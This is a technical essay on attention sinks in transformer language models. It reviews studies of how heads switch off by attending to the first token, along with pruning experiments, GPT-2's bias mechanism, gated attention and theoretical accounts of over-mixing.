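A measurement in OLMo-7B suggests another limit on the role of deactivation neurons. Guo and colleagues added 128 different tokens, one at a time, to the end of a short phrase and recorded the attention scores in layer 24. The scores for the first token (BOS) varied much less than the scores for ordinary tokens. If that is typical, heads in such models switch on mainly because the score of some content token rises while the BOS score stays roughly constant. Deactivation neurons would then have less effect on whether a head switches on, but one phrase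 and one layer are limited evidence.

### Removing heads that look idle

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test on 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. For each input, they scored how inactive each head looked, zeroed the outputs of the heads past a threshold, and checked the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They compared 12 scoring methods, based on six measurements, each with and without an adjustment for the average in the head's layer.

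They measured head outputs as well as attention weights because the weights alone don't show how much a head writes. A head that gives the first token 90% of its attention can still write a sizeable vector if the other 10% goes to tokens with long value vectors. It can also write almost nothing while ignoring the first token, if the tokens it attends to have very short value vectors.

When the team used attention to the first token as the score for choosing which heads to remove, they could remove 4.61% of heads on average and keep accuracy within 1% of the original. With the best of the eleven other scores for each model, they could remove 12.18%. Choosing the best score separately for each model slightly favors the other scores, but one of them, the head's average output length relative to the rest of its layer, was the best of all 12 in eight of the 14 models.

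The gap was widest in OLMo-2. In the 7B Instruct model, attention to the first token identified only 1.46% of heads as removable, against 19.54% for output length. I don't think this shows that a sink fails to silence heads, because the first token is hardly a sink in that model on MMLU. A head needed to give it an average of just 7.7% of its attention to rank in the top 15%, so many of the highest-scoring heads were probably not attending to it much.

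Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed heads permanently instead of choosing which to remove for each input. They first removed heads one at a time in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing a head with high average attention to BOS had almost no effect on MMLU accuracy, while removing other heads had more varied and sometimes harmful effects. They then removed, at the same time, the heads with the highest BOS attention.

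| Model | Heads removed | Average accuracy on eight tasks | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 0.648 to 0.641 | 10.21 to 11.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 0.649 to 0.643 | 17.31 to 19.87 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 0.716 to 0.694 | 10.18 to 13.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 0.673 to 0.631 | 7.71 to 20.55 |

With 12.5% of heads removed, the models lose very little accuracy. At 25%, Llama's perplexity nearly triples and its MMLU accuracy falls from 0.653 to 0.524, so not all of those heads were idle. Some damage is expected if heads switch on and off, because permanent removal deletes a head at every token, including the few where it is active. A high average does not show how important those few are.

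### The constant that an idle head adds

Some of the damage could instead come from removing constant vectors that were present when the rest of the model learned its weights. Even a head that attends only to BOS adds the same short vector at every position, and Sok and colleagues describe sink heads' contribution to the residual stream as nearly invariant. Removing a quarter of Llama's 1,024 heads deletes up to 256 of these vectors at once, and the team did not rescale anything to compensate.

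A better test would replace each head's output with its BOS vector instead of zero. Any remaining damage would then come from lost information about the text.

A head that adds only this constant is still off in the sense that it carries no information about the text, but only while its attention to BOS stays close to 100%. If that attention varies between 60% and 95%, the amount of the BOS vector in the output varies with it, and later layers could in principle detect how far the head is turned down.

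### How GPT-2 makes the first token the default

Ran-Milo and colleagues worked out where the sink in GPT-2 small comes from. GPT-2 adds learned biases to its queries and keys, which the formulas so far have left out. With the biases b_Q and b_K included, and before scaling, the score that a token d gives to a source token s has four parts:

(W_Q r_d) · (W_K r_s) + (W_Q r_d) · b_K + b_Q · (W_K r_s) + b_Q · b_K

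The second and fourth parts are the same for every source token, so the softmax cancels them. The third part depends only on the source token, so it raises or lowers that token's score by the same amount for every query. In most heads from layer 4 to layer 11 (counting from 1), this third part is much larger for the first position than for any other.

The first MLP layer turns the position embedding of the first token into a vector with large values in three coordinates, each more than 15 standard deviations from the average. The query bias and key weights of later heads are also large in these coordinates, so the dot product between the query and the first token's key is large, and the heads attend to the first token.

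To test this, the team changed one component at a time and measured the average attention to the first position. They used 300 texts of 40 tokens each, drawn equally from film reviews, maths problems and code, and counted only queries in the second half of each text.

| Change to GPT-2 small | Average attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 |
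| All MLP layers skipped | 0.283 |
| Key weights zeroed at the three large coordinates | 0.367 |
| Key weights zeroed at three random coordinates | 0.563 |
| First position embedding replaced with the second | 0.017 |
| All position embeddings removed | 0.099 |
| BOS token embedding set to zero | 0.561 |

Setting the BOS token's embedding to zero barely affects the sink, but replacing its position embedding removes it. So the head attends to the first position largely regardless of which token is there. After the first MLP, this attention depends on the processed position signal more than on the raw position embedding. Swapping the processed signal between the first two positions at that point reduced attention to the first position to 0.035, while swapping the directions of the raw position embeddings left it at 0.557.

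Without query biases, the first position still receives 0.251 of the attention in this test. That is about seven times the share it would get if attention were perfectly even (about 0.034), so the query biases don't fully explain the attention sink. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other components contribute and leave them for future work.

Deactivation neurons could be among those components, though this is an inference that the paper doesn't test. A neuron that fires at token d changes r_d, which appears only in the first two parts of the score. The second part cancels, so the neuron can act only through the first. The query bias would then set a default that all tokens share, and the neurons would adjust it at particular tokens.

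As in the earlier worked example, the adjustment is more effective when attention to BOS starts high. Adding 3 to the BOS score would raise attention to BOS from the average of 0.563 to 0.96. If the head instead spread its attention evenly across tokens, giving BOS 0.034, the same addition would raise it only to 0.41. An activation neuron that subtracted 3 from the BOS score would lower attention to BOS from the average to 0.06, turning the head on.

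The drop to 0.283 without MLPs can't be attributed to these neurons alone, because skipping every MLP also removes the first-layer signal that creates the sink, along with everything else that MLPs compute. Isolating the neurons' effect would require leaving the first position unchanged and removing MLP outputs only from the queries of later tokens. An average over heads and texts would also hide most of the switching, since a neuron that turns a head off at some tokens and an activation neuron that turns it on at others can leave the average unchanged.

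### Models with an explicit gate

If heads use the sink because they have no other way to turn off, a model that gives them another way shouldn't need the sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. They gave some of the models gates that multiply the attention output by a learned amount. They then measured the sink ratio, the share of heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds a set threshold.

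| What the gate depends on | One gate per channel | One gate per head | One gate per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current representation | 4.5% | 6.4% | 31.2% |
| Nothing (a fixed learned value) | 42.2% | 41.3% | 44.3% |

Without a gate, the sink ratio was 46.0%. Gates based only on the token's position lowered it only to 41.1%, and those based only on its original embedding lowered it only to 31.1%. Perplexity stayed between 10.0 and 10.2 throughout, so the models without sinks predicted text just as well.

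The sink nearly disappeared only when the gate could treat heads separately and respond to the current context. A gate shared by all heads can't turn off one head and leave another on, and a fixed gate can't turn a head off at one word and on at the next. This is strong evidence that sinks serve to switch heads off. The result also fits what deactivation neurons would have to do, since a neuron's activation depends on the current representation and affects different heads differently. But the experiment doesn't show that individual neurons control the sink.

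Another experiment by Sun and colleagues is harder to fit into this account. They trained models with the loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096, and the sink ratio fell to 13.0% while perplexity stayed at 10.1. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when predicting from a short context. It is not obvious why heads would stop needing an off switch in long contexts. Perhaps a head can average over thousands of value vectors that largely cancel out, which would already make its output small.

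### When the sink is the only way to turn off

In theory, a head could switch off without a sink by attending to several tokens whose value vectors add up to zero, or to the current token if its value vector is zero. In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) proved that neither is possible under certain conditions.

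Their proof concerns a head with two jobs. On some tokens its output must be exactly zero, which they call a hard attention switch. On others it must copy an earlier token, which can be any token except BOS. The conditions are as follows:

- The BOS value vector, after the output projection, is exactly zero.
- In every input sequence, the token vectors are either linearly independent or all on one side of some plane through the origin.
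- The outputs span as many dimensions as the inputs, so the value and output weights don't erase any direction that the head may need to copy.

If a silent head put some attention on tokens other than BOS, the weighted sum of their value vectors would have to be zero. Because the head's value weights map no nonzero vector to zero, the attention-weighted sum of the token vectors would have to be zero too. This is impossible if the token vectors are linearly independent, since their sum is zero only when every attention weight is zero. It is also impossible if they all lie on one side of a plane through the origin, since attention weights are never negative and the vectors can't cancel. So all the attention has to be on BOS.

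The second condition seems realistic. Súkeník and colleagues compared BOS with 256 other tokens in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B, and in the middle layers all 256 pointed away from BOS, which puts them on one side of a plane. The first condition is only approximately true, and a softmax can never put exactly 100% of attention on one token, so the theorem describes an ideal that real heads can only approach. The theorem also establishes where the attention must go but doesn't explain what sends it there.

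The same paper defines a soft switch, which lets a head attend to its own token as well. Such a head still writes something but moves no information between positions. In GPT-2 medium, 6% of heads put at least 40% of their attention on the current token, so low attention to BOS doesn't always mean that a head is gathering information from the context. Sinks are far more common, probably because they are easier to learn. In a simplified case with 256 distinct tokens, the usual training penalty is 16 times as large for the weights that make a head attend to its own token as for the weights that make a sink.

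### Preventing over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks have a broader purpose, which is to slow what they call over-mixing. Every attention layer blends information from different tokens, and after many layers, the tokens' vectors can become too similar to tell apart. A head that attends to BOS slows this process because it blends in almost nothing.

Their theory predicts more sinks in larger models, and they found this in the Llama 3.1 family. In the 8B model, 46% of heads give BOS at least 80% of their attention on average, compared with 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. In small models they trained themselves, sinks were almost absent with a context of 128 tokens and much more common at 2,048. This fits poorly with the results of Sun and colleagues, whose much larger model had a sink ratio of 42.1% when trained on contexts of at most 256 tokens.

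The most direct test is less convincing. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through the other tokens' vectors. It spread much further when they left out the BOS token. But leaving out BOS can break a model that always had it in training. In one of their small models, removing it raised the validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The change in Gemma could have spread further partly because the model was no longer working properly.

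Súkeník and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping BOS and replacing the attention weights with uniform ones when they calculated each layer's output. Tokens became more similar in all the models they tested, including GPT-2 XL. They also point out that preventing over-mixing doesn't require switching a head off, because a head in which each token attends only to itself doesn't mix tokens either.

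The two accounts are mostly compatible, since turning off a head also stops it from mixing. They differ on what should determine when a head turns off. To limit mixing, a head could stay off at nearly all tokens, largely regardless of what they are, but to turn off only where its particular job isn't needed, it has to respond closely to the text. Deactivation neurons would be useful in the second case.

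### Neurons that create the sink

Researchers have also linked a single neuron to attention sinks in Llama 2 7B, but its function differs from that of GPT-2's attention deactivation neurons. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that the first token can attend only to itself, so its vector isn't averaged with others as the vectors of all later tokens are. When they blocked the token at index 10 from attending to earlier tokens, it became a sink too.

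They then traced the effect to what they call super neurons. Neuron 7890 in layer 1 has unusually large input weights, activates very strongly on the first token and barely activates on the others. Its output goes almost entirely into a few coordinates of the residual stream, and the sink appears in the next layer.

Like a BOS neuron, neuron 7890 acts at the first position, so it affects the key there and not the queries of later tokens. It helps explain why Llama 2 has an attention sink, much as the first MLP layer does for GPT-2 small, but not why a head attends to the sink from some tokens and not others.

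None of these teams traced that switching to individual neurons. Guo and colleagues cite attention deactivation neurons as one proposed mechanism for sinks, but they explain sinks by a feedback loop during training. A small BOS value makes BOS a harmless place to put attention, and the extra attention pushes the value closer to zero.
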